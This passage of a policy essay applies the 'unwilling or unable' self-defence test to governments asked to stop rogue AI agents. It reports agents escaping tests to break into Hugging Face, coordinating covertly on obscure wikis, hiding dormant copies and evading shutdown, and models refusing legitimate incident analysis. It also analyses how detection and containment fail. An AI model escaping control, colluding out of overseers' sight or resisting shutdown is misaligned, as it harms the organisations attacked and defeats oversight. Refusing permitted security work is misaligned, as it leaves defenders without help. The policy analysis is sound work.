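Other governments will notice how the coercer treats this host. They will be slower to admit weakness if it punishes a host that admitted it honestly, and more of them will feign weakness if it pays a host that was pretending. *U* and *H* should include these effects, but nobody can measure them well.

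The rule also leaves out harm to people in the host state unless the coercer chooses to count it. Strikes and sanctions can hurt them whether or not their government is honest. If that harm is 0.5 on the same scale, the threshold falls from 25 to 12.5 per cent, and pressure is no longer justified at the estimate of 14 per cent. If the harm is 1 or more, pressure is never justified with the other values unchanged.

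### The unwilling-or-unable test

Even when force looks like the best choice, it may be illegal. The UN Charter prohibits states from using force against one another, but Article 51 preserves their right to defend themselves against an armed attack. Force in self-defence must be necessary and proportionate. Supporters of the unwilling-or-unable test say that a state attacked by an armed group abroad must assess whether the group's host is willing and able to suppress it. If it is, force is unnecessary and therefore unlawful. If not, the victim state may use as much force as it needs to end the threat.

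The test concerns continuing threats. It does not let a state bomb another for refusing to extradite a suspect who no longer endangers anyone.

To give the test more content, Deeks proposes six factors, which she drew mostly from what states had said over two centuries in defence of their own uses of force:

1. **Consent or cooperation.** The victim state should seek the host's consent, or failing that a joint operation. With consent, it does not need the test at all. Two governments are also likely to know more about the target than one, and forces that are working together are less likely to shoot at each other by accident.
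2. **The threat.** The victim state should consider how many fighters there are, how senior and how sophisticated they are, and how soon they may attack again. It can reasonably demand more of the host if it expects several attacks within a week.
3. **A request, and time to respond.** The victim state should ask the host to deal with the group and give it a reasonable time, which depends on how imminent the next attack is. Otherwise the host may have failed to act only because it did not know about the group.
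4. **Control and capacity.** The victim state should assess whether the host governs the area and has adequate forces. When the United States attacked North Vietnamese forces in Cambodia in 1970, it said they had driven Cambodian officials out of the border area. Prince Sihanouk, Cambodia's former leader, had admitted that he could not remove them.
5. **The host's plan.** If the host proposes a way to deal with the group, the victim state must assess it in good faith. It should not demand complete success, which no army could promise. If in doubt, it should let the host try.
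6. **Past dealings.** The victim state may draw conclusions from how the host answered earlier requests, unless the host has since changed its government or improved its forces. It should still make a new request.

The fourth factor is harder to apply when a host is getting stronger. In 2002 Russia bombed Chechen rebels in Georgia's Pankisi Gorge, saying Georgia could not control the area. A few months earlier, the United States had begun training Georgian troops to control it. Deeks suggests the training may be one reason other states condemned the bombing.

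#### When a victim state need not ask

Deeks allows two exceptions to the third factor. The first is for an attack already under way, which may leave no time for a request. The second is for cases where a request would be futile or would damage the victim state's security. This applies above all when the victim state has very strong reasons to think that the host is colluding with the group and would warn it, as the United States feared Pakistan might warn bin Laden.

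Neither ordinary hostility nor political inability on the host's part excuses the victim state from asking it to act. The United States asked the Taliban to act against al-Qaeda despite the Taliban's sympathy for the group, and a host that expects an attack on its territory may decide that protecting such a group is no longer worthwhile. In 1878 the US secretary of state wrote to the American envoy in Mexico about Mexico's duty to stop cross-border raiders, although the US government knew that Mexican leaders faced or feared public hostility to the United States.

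#### Colombia's raid into Ecuador

Deeks applies her factors to Colombia's air attack on 1 March 2008 on a camp less than two kilometres inside Ecuador. The attack killed Raúl Reyes, second-in-command of the Colombian rebel army FARC, and about twenty other people. Colombia had not asked Ecuador to arrest Reyes. Its defence minister later said this was "because we didn't trust Ecuador."

Ecuador's record was mixed. It had taken part in three joint missions against the FARC and said it had destroyed 47 of the group's camps in 2007. But the FARC still had several camps in Ecuador, and Colombia's president counted some forty incursions from there in five years. This record could fit either an overstretched government or one that destroyed empty camps and left the important ones alone.

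Colombian troops took computers from the camp, and the files indicated that Ecuador's security minister had met Reyes the month before. This made Colombia's fear that Ecuador would warn him look reasonable, but Colombia got the files only by attacking. Its case depends on what it knew before the attack. *Unwilling or Unable* concludes that the case would have been much stronger if Colombia had already held such intelligence and later published it.

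The factors resemble the diagnostic tests in the previous section, and they would at least have required Colombia to explain itself. However, the state that wants to use force still decides how much weight to give each factor. Deeks also accepts that her method favours such states, because she relied mainly on their own explanations.

### Whether the test is law

A rule becomes customary international law only if states follow it widely and consistently, and do so because they believe it is the law. Critics say the unwilling-or-unable test meets neither condition.

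Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer, made this case in *Ashley Deeks’ Problematic Defense of the “Unwilling or Unable” Test*, published on Opinio Juris. Deeks traces the test partly to the old law of neutrality, but that law governed wars between states. Heller says she also leaves out contrary cases, such as Israel's 1985 raid on the Palestine Liberation Organization's headquarters in Tunis, which other states condemned. He also quotes a footnote in which she says she found no state clearly claiming to follow the test out of legal obligation.

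In *The Absence of Practice Supporting the “Unwilling or Unable” Test* (Opinio Juris), Heller wrote that Deeks's section on armed groups cited only two states that officially endorsed the test, Britain and the United States. This understates Deeks's evidence, because elsewhere in her article she quotes Israel in 1981 and Turkey in 1996 using the phrase "unwilling or unable" at the United Nations. But both states were defending their own attacks, and a rule needs support from states that are not using it as an excuse.

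*The ‘Unwilling or Unable’ Test* (Corten, 2016) examines what governments said at the UN about the war against the Islamic State in Syria, which gave the test's supporters a chance to show wider agreement. Of the fifteen states in the coalition bombing Syria, only the United States, Canada, Australia and Turkey explicitly invoked the test there, and Germany did so implicitly. The Arab members of the coalition gave no legal argument. Canada's foreign minister told parliament in October 2014 that Canada had no legal basis for acting in Syria, but less than six months later Canada informed the Security Council that it had one.

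Russia, Venezuela, Ecuador, Iran and Cuba all objected to the strikes or to the breach of Syria's sovereignty. Many other states said nothing, but Corten does not count their silence as agreement, partly because Syria itself made no formal protest for about a year.

Corten's deeper objection is that the American argument turns a host state's duty to try to stop armed groups into a duty to succeed. Existing law forbids a state to tolerate armed groups that attack others, and so requires reasonable efforts against them. Syria was fighting the Islamic State and had asked for help, but the American argument treated Syria's failure to defeat the group as sufficient grounds for force. The United States also had not sought Syria's consent, so it did not meet even the first of Deeks's factors.

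#### The replies

Supporters answer that the test follows from the existing rule that force must be necessary. Force is unnecessary if the host will deal with the group, but it may be the only way to stop the next attack if the host won't. On this view, the test restricts self-defence rather than extending it.

Heller replied in the discussion below his Opinio Juris post that this assumes the point in dispute. The test restricts a right of self-defence against armed groups only if that right exists even when the host is not responsible for their attacks. He argued that states had consistently rejected that idea before September 2001.

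In *Self-Defence Against Non-State Actors*, Brunnée and Toope (2017) reject the "unwilling or unable" test as current law, but find that it has become much more widely accepted that armed groups can themselves commit an armed attack. They also concede that requiring states to put up with urgent threats would ask too much of them. The remaining dispute is about when a victim state may act inside a host state that did not support the attack.

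Supporters also point to experts, including the UN investigator Philip Alston, who presented the test as law in a report on targeted killing. Heller answers that Alston did not analyse what states do and believe. In *The Seemingly Inexorable March of “Unwilling or Unable” Through the Academy* (Opinio Juris, 2015), Heller complained that scholars and former legal advisers, rather than states, were endorsing the test.

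#### How many states accept it

In *Who Is on Board with "Unwilling or Unable"?*, Deeks wrote that a growing number of states accepted the test. An October 2016 survey, summarised by Brunnée and Toope, counted ten states that endorsed it explicitly: the United States, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands, the Czech Republic, Canada, Australia, Russia, Turkey and Israel. Belgium, Iran and South Africa endorsed it implicitly. Nine others were ambiguous, and Cuba, Ecuador, Syria and Venezuela objected.

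Brunnée and Toope think this overstates the support. They count only five backers: the United States, Israel, Australia and Turkey, which were clear, and Britain, which was ambiguous. They think Germany and Belgium defended a narrower position. Both states argued that Syria had lost effective control of the territory the Islamic State held, and relied on a Security Council resolution that had recognised the group's control.

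On the other side, the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of 120 states, declared in September 2016 that Article 51 "should not be re-written or re-interpreted". The statement did not mention the test, so it is weaker evidence than 120 separate objections would be. But even the higher count of supporters is only a small minority of the world's states. These counts are about a decade old, and the test's legal status remains unsettled.

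### What an unable host has done wrong

In *Disentangling the Unwilling or Unable Standard for Foreign Intervention*, Ohlin argues that the two halves of the "unwilling or unable" test need different justifications. A host unwilling to stop an armed group is at fault, which can justify overriding its sovereignty, but an unable host has done nothing comparable. Ohlin suggests that an attack on an unable host's territory may create a true conflict of rights, in which the victim state has a right to enter and the host has a right to resist.

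If he is right, the distinction between inability and pretense still matters after a victim state has decided to use force, because it affects whether the host may lawfully use force in response.

A commenter on one of Heller's posts used the same distinction to argue that if a host is merely unable, the victim state should first offer help, and the host becomes unwilling only if it refuses. Offering help first is sensible, but a refusal does not prove unwillingness. Saleh turned down American ground troops while privately agreeing to American strikes.

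Host states have their own objections. RSIL's *The ‘Unwilling or Unable’ Doctrine and the View from Pakistan* says that the doctrine is not yet law and that many states, particularly in the Global South, object that it rewrites the right of self-defence. Syria told the Security Council that any action on its territory required coordination with its government. Brunnée and Toope point out that a willing but weak host cannot satisfy the test by its own efforts, so it can only consent to foreign force or be subjected to it without consent.

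A host may claim more control than it has if admitting weakness could bring an attack. Georgia repeatedly assured other states that it was ready to restore order in the Pankisi Gorge by itself, and it had a strong reason to say so with Russian aircraft nearby. A coercer should therefore find an admission of inability more believable when it exposes the host to force than when it only brings the host money.

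### Inability at the International Criminal Court

International criminal law defines inability more precisely. Article 17 of the International Criminal Court's founding statute normally requires the court to leave a case to a state that is investigating or prosecuting it, unless that state is unwilling or unable to do so genuinely.

To find inability, the judges consider whether "a total or substantial collapse or unavailability of its national judicial system" prevents the state from obtaining the accused or the necessary evidence and testimony, or from otherwise carrying out its proceedings. Unwillingness has separate signs: proceedings meant to shield the suspect, or an unjustified delay or lack of independence or impartiality that is inconsistent with an intent to bring him to justice.

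Article 17's definition of inability is narrower than the one a coercer needs. Yemen failed to seize al-Harithi in Marib because its army was weak among the tribes, and its courts had not collapsed. A lawyer could argue that the courts were "unavailable" in territory the government did not control, but that word does not obviously cover a failed raid. Article 17 also has no category for leaders who say they would be overthrown if they complied.

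The signs of unwillingness are easier to borrow. For example, a coercer could ask whether Pakistan convicted Sajid Mir of financing terrorism partly to shield him from trial over the Mumbai attacks.

Under Article 17, independent judges decide whether the state is unable, and the state can argue its case before them. If they find that it is unable, the Court may try the suspect. Under the unwilling-or-unable test, the state that wants to use force makes the first judgment alone, and a mistake can kill people before anyone reviews it. A vague definition of "unable" is therefore more dangerous under this test than in a court.

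## Could a government find and stop rogue AI agents on its territory

No government has yet had to answer a demand that it stop rogue AI agents on its territory. News coverage up to late November 2026 describes no population of agents that keeps itself running without an owner's permission. But several times that year, AI developers' own agents got into other organisations' computers, and the developers had trouble noticing. Their difficulty is the best evidence so far of how hard it might be for a government to find and stop rogue agents.

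### What happened in 2026

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. People had assumed there were one or two attacking agents, but METR, a research institute that investigated, counted roughly 700, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* also reports that a Gemini model entered the systems of three companies in May and that an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics in June.

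As far as the companies have disclosed, these agents ran on computers belonging to their developers or to firms testing for them, so those companies could stop them by ending the test. In September a United Nations scientific panel described loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. OpenAI failed to constrain its agents. The computer scientist Stuart Russell considers that a significant loss of control because the agents also took over a large part of the company's computing infrastructure. But nothing public suggests that OpenAI was unable to stop them once it understood what they were doing.

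The closest thing to a self-sustaining population of AI agents was a criminal tool that the security company Symantec caught with a decoy imitating an unprotected AI service, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) reported in October. The agent ran on AI services hijacked from other people, who paid for the computing, and its operators had authorised it to take up to 100,000 actions without human approval. Symantec thought the design was "meant to sustain itself", with each break-in able to provide the resources for the next, according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*. But people built and launched this agent, and Symantec did not say how many victims there were.

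Experts disagree about whether agents could soon operate beyond their owners' reach. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September that a swarm capable of taking over the internet might be only six to twelve months away. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called such a takeover unlikely anytime soon in Business Standard's *Worries about AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenario* (2026). He said the fear would feel more realistic with evidence that a model could replicate itself on other systems. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) had reported in May that an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, copied itself between test machines. Thickstun also objected that very little of the world's hardware can run the best models. If so, a government searching for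 agents that run on those models would have fewer places to look.

### Finding agents when their owner does not know

OpenAI's technical report on the July attack, together with what Hugging Face announced at the time, gives this sequence:

- **26 May.** Around this date, an OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June.** A monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to a hacking test and advised that they did not need to stop the test.
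- **5 July.** After a second alarm, staff shut down an internal service that agents had taken over. The company resumed its hacking tests two days later.
- **11–13 July.** Agents broke into Hugging Face.
- **16 July.** Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it.
- **19 July.** OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own network.
- **20 July.** OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably behind the attack.

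When Hugging Face announced the attack, it did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI did not know either. It contacted Hugging Face that day to ask about the attack, and four days later asked for help cancelling stolen passwords and keys that its investigators had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realized only then that the two companies were dealing with the same incident, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

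Most of this comes from OpenAI, which had an obvious interest in looking careless rather than dishonest. But the company disclosed three earlier warnings that it had failed to put together, and it announced its responsibility the day after it made the connection. OpenAI probably didn't know earlier, so if a government had asked it on 16 July whether the attackers were its agents, it would have given a wrong answer in good faith.

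OpenAI already had the information. One team had seen the messages in May and the people on call had seen the alarm in June, but the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not understand what the messages meant. OpenAI lost track of the agents because people did not share what they knew, and nobody had to protect the agents, as someone might in a divided state.

Other discoveries took longer. An Anthropic model gained access to real computer systems during a test in January 2026, and the company's first review of such incidents missed it. Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 September, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents target obscure sites, Anthropic reveals 4th hacking incident* (2026). The company had complete records, but a great many of them, and its audit covered 481 million transcripts, according to Rzeczpospolita's *AI wymknęła się spod kontroli. Ujawniono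 szczegóły. W sprawie jest „polski wątek”*.

A government would usually start with less information than the agent's owner. It does not have the transcripts, and it may not know which company to ask. Hugging Face reported the July attack to law enforcement, but OpenAI made the connection.

Public traces of agents' activity don't help much if nobody looks at them. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published on collusion.wiki, reports about 18,000 posts by OpenAI agents on an old German-language wiki, where they shared answers to a research task. Anyone could have read the posts, but people had edited the site only about twenty times in the previous decade, and nobody found the agents for months. Their activity fell sharply a day after OpenAI employees found out, probably because the company stepped in.

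More such sites turned up as more people searched. Early reports gave at least ten, and one team later confirmed 23. Its leader, Sydney Von Arx, told Reuters that nobody knew the real total.

Governments will also get false alarms. In November 2026, technology outages disrupted Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and the US aviation regulator. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, said on television that one of his technology contacts suspected a superintelligent AI was responsible. Investigators have pointed instead to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026). A government that shut down data centers because of a false alarm would cause serious damage without stopping a rogue agent, and people would be less willing to accept a later shutdown.

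### Finding the machines

A government that knows rogue agents are on its territory still has to find out which computers they are using. The agents might be running in a commercial data center, in a hidden facility, or on ordinary computers in offices, universities and homes.

A government can easily find a commercial data center, but rogue agents running inside it may look like any other customer. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technology, told the Associated Press that an agent might rent computing power from a cloud provider, either paying for it itself or using an account paid for by people who don't know it is there. Satellite images can't reveal such agents, so the government needs the provider's records of who is paying and what is running.

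#### Hidden facilities

To find a hidden facility, the government has to look for the specialised chips that advanced models run on. Researchers usually describe a site's size by the number of H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, that would match its computing power.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) collects public figures on the location and ownership of AI chips. Epoch AI, a research group, has identified facilities that hold 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. That share is a poor guide to what a determined search would find, because Epoch looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources. It has linked many more of the chips, 15.7 million, to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remainder is also traceable, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

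Large data centers are much easier to find than small ones. A facility equivalent to 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of its size. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment resembles that on the roof of a hospital or supermarket. At 100, the facility fits inside a 12-metre shipping container, and millions of ordinary businesses each use a similar amount of electricity.

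These limits apply to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten say that outsiders cannot rule out deliberately hidden facilities of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, although the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. They also acknowledge that the 10-megawatt limit rests on a single study and that intelligence agencies may do better than published research suggests.

An earlier paper, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), similarly estimates in an appendix that a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 AI chips if it already had the chips. Each cluster would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes.

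Scher and Thiergart considered a government that hides chips from other governments. A private owner would have a harder time hiding chips from his own government, which can demand electricity records, fly over the site and send inspectors. A host is therefore much better placed to find a large facility than the foreign governments asking it to, but only slightly better placed to find a container's worth of chips.

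#### How many chips an agent needs

Barnett (2026) says in *The Closing Window* that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but one copy can then run on a cluster of only a few. Thickstun, however, said that the best current models need massive data centers just to run, which would mean a government could largely ignore small sites. The two statements are easier to reconcile if Thickstun was thinking of what a company needs to serve all its customers.

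Suppose one copy of an agent needs eight chips, an invented but reasonable figure. A hidden cluster of 5,000 chips could then run 625 copies, and a container with 100 chips could run twelve. Twelve copies would be enough for the agent to start again after the government had shut down everything else.

Thickstun is right that suitable hardware is concentrated. According to Barnett, the vast majority of AI computing power is in relatively few large data centers, and most AI chips are in the United States. So most copies of a large model would probably be on machines with a known owner. The remaining copies would be harder to find and stop, as would smaller models, which can run on much more ordinary equipment.

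If the agents run on scattered machines, investigators would have to trace them from their online activity. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) suggests tracing an agent through its IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, or using software that recognises AI-written text. It warns that the search could be "very difficult or effectively impossible" if many copies were running on home computers or on a botnet, a network of machines taken over without their owners' knowledge.

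### Reaching the machines and stopping them

Once a government has found the machines, it has four main ways to stop the agents on them. Orders and seizures target particular computers. Cutting the network or the electricity requires much less knowledge of where the agents are, but affects everyone else in the area.

| Means | Authority needed | Skill needed | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order a cloud provider to shut down accounts or machines | A law or court order that binds the provider | The provider must be able to tell which customers are agents | Copies on other machines, and providers that answer only to a foreign government |
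| Seize the machines | A warrant, and control of the ground they stand on | Police who can find the right computers, and specialists who can preserve the evidence | Every copy on a machine the police did not take |
| Cut network connections | Power over the companies that run the networks | Little to disconnect a whole region, much more to block only the agents | Copies that keep running offline, and satellite links |
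| Cut electricity | Control of the grid, and usually emergency powers | Little to switch it off, a great deal to avoid killing people | Sites with generators or batteries, and copies that restart when the power returns |

#### One data center

The easiest case is a group of agents confined to one data center. A single operator controls the building, knows which machines are in it and can cut their power from one place. The government only needs to order the operator to do so, and can send in the police if the operator refuses. Barnett and colleagues call this "relatively technically straightforward" and see no technological obstacle to controlling AI work at the level of a data center.

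The government may still lack the legal power to order a shutdown. In July 2026, members of the US Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require AI companies to create a single access point for shutting down their systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI bot's rogue attack rattles industry leaders, policymakers and consumers*. The bill suggests that its sponsors thought existing powers were inadequate, even in the country with the most AI chips. The switch would work on agents still on the company's machines, but not on copies running elsewhere.

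Speed is a further problem. In July the agents gained administrator control over several of Hugging Face's computing clusters in under 13 hours, according to Willison's timeline. A government that must hold a meeting and get approval from a judge and a minister may well act only after the agents have spread from one data center to several. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes automatic circuit breakers for accidents, modelled on the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast. Governments could install these in advance with fairly little political difficulty. Against a system that actively resists control, he recommends a planned series of increasingly severe measures, each requiring deliberate authorisation.

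A government may also have less technical skill available than it expects. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with leading American AI models, the models refused because of their safety rules, and the company used a Chinese model instead. Police in a small country could meet the same refusals and have fewer specialists to fall back on.

#### Scattered and private machines

Once the agents are on machines with thousands of different owners, the government has no single party it can order to stop them. Most owners would not know anything was wrong. Reid and colleagues note that no central authority governs agents that operate through public infrastructure. Each provider, network company and private owner controls only its own part.

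The criminal agent that Symantec found had instructions to reinfect systems it had already compromised, so an owner might have to clean the same machine more than once. Symantec's decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of internet addresses, but these figures cover all its traffic, and Symantec could not say how many separate attackers were behind it. A government trying to clear its territory would have to sort through similar records, contact each owner and persuade them to switch off a machine that seemed to be working normally.

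Barnett and colleagues rate the technology for monitoring or restricting consumer computers as low in readiness, meaning it has no working prototypes. They doubt whether anyone could shut down a system that had spread widely across personal computers.

#### Machines in territory the government does not control

A government may know which compound holds the machines and still be unable to enter it. In 2001, Yemen's army had to ask permission to search al-Harithi's compound. Police would face much the same difficulty if an armed group were protecting a building full of AI chips, perhaps because the agents were earning the group money.

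But computers depend on electricity and network connections, which a fugitive can do without. A cluster of 5,000 chips needs 6 megawatts day and night, and agents need a network connection to do much outside the building. If the cables and power lines cross land that the government holds, it can cut them without sending in soldiers. The armed group can respond with generators and satellite terminals, though fuel for 6 megawatts is expensive and hard to bring in unnoticed. A few dozen chips would be much easier to keep running.

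#### Extreme measures

If every targeted method fails, the remaining ones are very destructive. In a 2025 report for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, Vermeer analysed three options for stopping a rogue AI worldwide. Gruetzemacher lists them as a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and "tool AI", meaning narrower AI programs used against the rogue system.

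This kind of electromagnetic pulse would normally come from a nuclear explosion above the atmosphere, and would disrupt electronics on the ground over a wide area. Barnett, who cites the report, warns that even these measures might not be enough, because some data centers are shielded against such a pulse.

Very few host governments could use either of the first two methods. Only a state with nuclear weapons and missiles could produce the pulse, which would also damage neighbouring countries. No single government can switch off the global internet, since many companies and states run parts of it. A host can at most disconnect itself. That would stop copies of the agent on its territory from acting abroad, but they could keep running at home, and copies elsewhere would be unaffected.

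For most governments, then, these options matter more as things another country might do to them than as things they could do themselves. A foreign power that believed the danger was extreme might cut cables or strike power stations on the host's territory. That threat could push a reluctant host to act, but it would not help a host that did not know where the machines were.

### Holding the agents

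When police seize a computer with a copy of an AI agent on it, the agent's other copies keep running elsewhere, which cannot happen when they arrest a person.

Copies of a model are easy to make and hide. Barnett puts the weights of the largest openly available models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Developers also make many copies during training and save intermediate versions. Even a developer that deleted all of them might be unable to prove it to another government, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion of model weights "an unsolved problem".

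A copy can also be dangerous when it is not running. Gruetzemacher warns that a system resisting control could leave dormant copies on many devices, ready to restart when a government relaxes its emergency measures. He therefore distinguishes containing the system, which stops it from operating, from neutralising it, which has to happen before power and network access are restored. If a government restores them while dormant copies remain, it will have to contain the system again. It may not know that copies remain, because a file on a disk draws no power and sends no messages that could reveal it.

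#### How fast the government must work

A simple calculation shows how much a few missed copies matter. All the figures here are invented.

Suppose that rogue copies double every two weeks. In one week they multiply by the square root of two, or about 1.41. If the government removes a share *r* of them at the start of each week, the number at the end of the week is the number at the beginning multiplied by

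(1 − *r*) × 1.41

The total shrinks only if this is less than 1, which requires *r* to be more than about 29 per cent. If a government removed a quarter of all copies every week, the total would still grow.

Suppose the country has 10,000 copies, 4,000 of them on machines the government cannot find or reach, and the government removes the other 6,000 in a single day. The remaining 4,000 have to multiply by 2.5 to restore the total, which takes about 1.3 doublings, or 2.6 weeks.

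Steady removal also fails. To keep the total at 10,000, the government has to remove about 2,930 copies each week. If new copies appear on the same kinds of machine as the old ones, that is 49 per cent of the copies within reach in the first week and 67 per cent in the second. By the third week, 8,000 copies are out of reach, and the government can remove only the other 2,000, which is fewer than it needs to.

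A real population of agents would not grow like this forever, because it would run out of machines. At eight chips each, 4,000 copies of a large model need 32,000 chips. If the hardware beyond the government's reach could run only 5,000 copies, growth there would stop at 5,000, and the government could keep the total close to that number by removing the copies on all other hardware.

The government can also slow the spread. If the copies doubled every eight weeks instead of every two, it would need to remove only a little over 8 per cent a week, and the 4,000 hidden copies would take more than ten weeks to restore the total. Barnett and colleagues suggest strict identity checks at cloud providers, online financial services and websites that offer paid work, to make it harder for agents to get money or computing power. Such checks don't require police raids, but they do need new rules and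 some cooperation from companies.

Delays in detection also matter a lot in the same calculation. OpenAI tied its agents to the Hugging Face attack nine days after the break-in began. A population of agents that doubled every two weeks would grow by more than half in nine days. It would grow fifteenfold in the 55 days from 26 May, when an OpenAI team first noticed something odd, to 20 July.

### Handing over what foreigners ask for

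Transfer is the easiest step in one respect, because a government can send a copy of the weights abroad without transporting a prisoner or needing an extradition treaty. But sending a copy doesn't remove the agents from its territory, and it creates another copy that someone has to guard.

Foreign investigators are likely to want the model weights less than the seized machines, the payment records of the accounts the agents used, and the logs showing where else the agents went. A host state can usually supply these if its police preserved them, but police who simply unplugged the machines may not have done so.

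Some of the evidence may be in another country. The researchers who found the agents' posts on the German-language wiki could read them, but only OpenAI had the records of the agents' reasoning, which would have revealed much more about their strategy. A host government may depend on a foreign developer in the same way. In that case it cannot hand over the evidence even if it wants to, and the developer may be a company from the state demanding that evidence.

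### Staying in power afterwards

Shutting down one data center would inconvenience its customers, but cutting the electricity to a region could kill people. Gruetzemacher notes that a widespread power outage could affect life-support equipment that very many people rely on. He expects leaders to be more willing to order such measures if the country has prepared for them, for example with secure supplies of food and medicine.

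Even a short computer outage can cause great disruption. In 2024 a faulty update from one cybersecurity company grounded flights and interrupted hospitals, banks and government offices around the world. Leaders who remember this may refuse to order a similar outage on purpose, particularly if the agents are mostly harming other countries.

Barnett expects this to get worse, because societies will come to depend on AI in their economies, armed forces and daily life. A government whose tax office and hospitals run on the same data centers as the rogue agents would have to shut down its own services to stop them. If its leaders expect to lose office for doing so, they are politically unable to act in the same sense that the Taliban claimed to be when they said Afghans would overthrow them. The government's claim would probably be more believable, because voters who had lost their electricity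 would know it was responsible.

### Which governments could manage which steps

Governments differ in which of these steps they could complete. The grouping below is a rough judgment based on the evidence above, and a country may fit more than one row.

| Type of government | Steps it could probably complete | Where it would probably fail |
|---|---|---|
| Home to large AI developers and cloud companies | Find and shut down agents in commercial data centers, and supply the developers' records | Finding agents before the companies notice them, and clearing private machines |
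| Capable police, but few AI companies of its own | Find large hidden facilities, seize machines and preserve evidence | Getting account records and logs from foreign companies in time |
| Firm control of the networks, but few technical specialists | Disconnect a region or the whole country | Telling which machines hold the agents, and knowing when it is safe to reconnect |
| Does not control all its territory | Cut cables and power lines that cross land it holds | Entering the sites, and stopping machines that have their own power |
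| Divided, with one agency using or protecting the agents | Any of the steps, if the protecting agency does not find out beforehand | Keeping a raid secret, and stopping copies from moving before it |

The United States is the clearest example of the first type. It has most of the chips and several of the leading developers, and its agencies have authority over both. Yet in July, an American company's agents attacked another company for three days before anybody knew whose they were.

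Technical skill and political control do not always go together. A government with firm control of its networks may find it easier than a democracy to disconnect a province, because it has less to fear from courts and voters. But if it cannot identify the machines running the agents, it can only keep the province disconnected and hope that this works, while the harm from the outage grows every day.

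No government in any row could be sure of holding every copy by itself. Even if it cleared its own territory, the agents could return from a machine in another country, where it has no right to send police and may have no one to ask for help. A small state with a few data centers could do everything a foreign government reasonably asked and still have rogue agents on its territory again a month later.

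## Judging a government that says it cannot stop AI agents

A government that cannot remove every copy of a rogue agent from its territory can usually still switch off a specific machine once someone identifies it. A host that says "We cannot stop them" may therefore be right about the agents as a whole but still able to stop those in a particular building. Before testing the claim, the coercer should ask which machines the host means and which step in shutting them down fails.

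The tests for judging states that host fugitives still help with AI agents, but they apply differently because an agent can run in many places at once and loses little when one copy stops.

### Naming a server

The coercer can tell the host the address of one server that is running agents and see whether the host shuts it down. This risks less than sharing the locations of the Pakistani bomb workshops did in 2011, because if the agents flee, the coercer loses track of only a few copies. But the test is also easier to cheat, because agents can run as many copies. A host that is sheltering them can switch off every machine that foreigners name and leave the others running, whereas the Taliban could not have surrendered bin Laden and still sheltered him.

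The coercer learns more if the server stays on than if it goes off. If a host has the exact address of a commercial data center in its own capital and leaves the agents running there, its claim that it cannot stop them is hard to believe. If the server is in a compound held by an armed group, the host may be unable to get in.

When the named server does go offline, the coercer learns something only if it knows of other machines that it did not name. Suppose it knows that one account rents ten servers from the same provider, and it names one of them. A host that is really looking would ask the provider who pays for that server and would find the other nine. If only the named server goes offline, the host either did not ask or is deliberately leaving the others running. The unnamed machines must be ones that an honest host could find by following up the tip. Copies on home computers would not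 work, because an honest host would probably miss them too.

A server can also appear to be off from abroad when the host has only blocked its foreign connections. The agents may also leave before anyone switches the machine off. In Pakistan, when targets left early, it suggested that an official had leaked the plan, but AI agents might instead have read the government's messages. Participants in one run of RAND's exercise on a rogue-agent attack pointed out that such agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications. The coercer can reduce doubt about the source of a leak by delivering the server's address on paper, to one official in person. If the agents still leave early, a human leak becomes more likely.

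### Comparing with other shutdowns

A government that takes dissident websites offline within hours, or regularly raids illegal gambling servers, has the legal powers and the staff to shut down a server once it knows the address. If it then takes three weeks to act on a server running AI agents, hosted by a similar provider in the same city, it probably does not want to act.

This comparison is little help in judging whether the host can find agents that nobody has pointed out. Gambling sites have to advertise their addresses to customers, and dissidents want people to read their sites, but agents can stay hidden from almost everyone. Unlicensed cryptocurrency mines are a closer match because their owners also hide them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, mines and data centers both use a lot of electricity at a nearly constant rate, day and night. A government that often finds small illegal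 mines from electricity records could probably find a cluster of AI chips of the same size, though officials might need to go inside to tell whether it was a mine or AI chips.

#### Russia's arrest of the REvil gang

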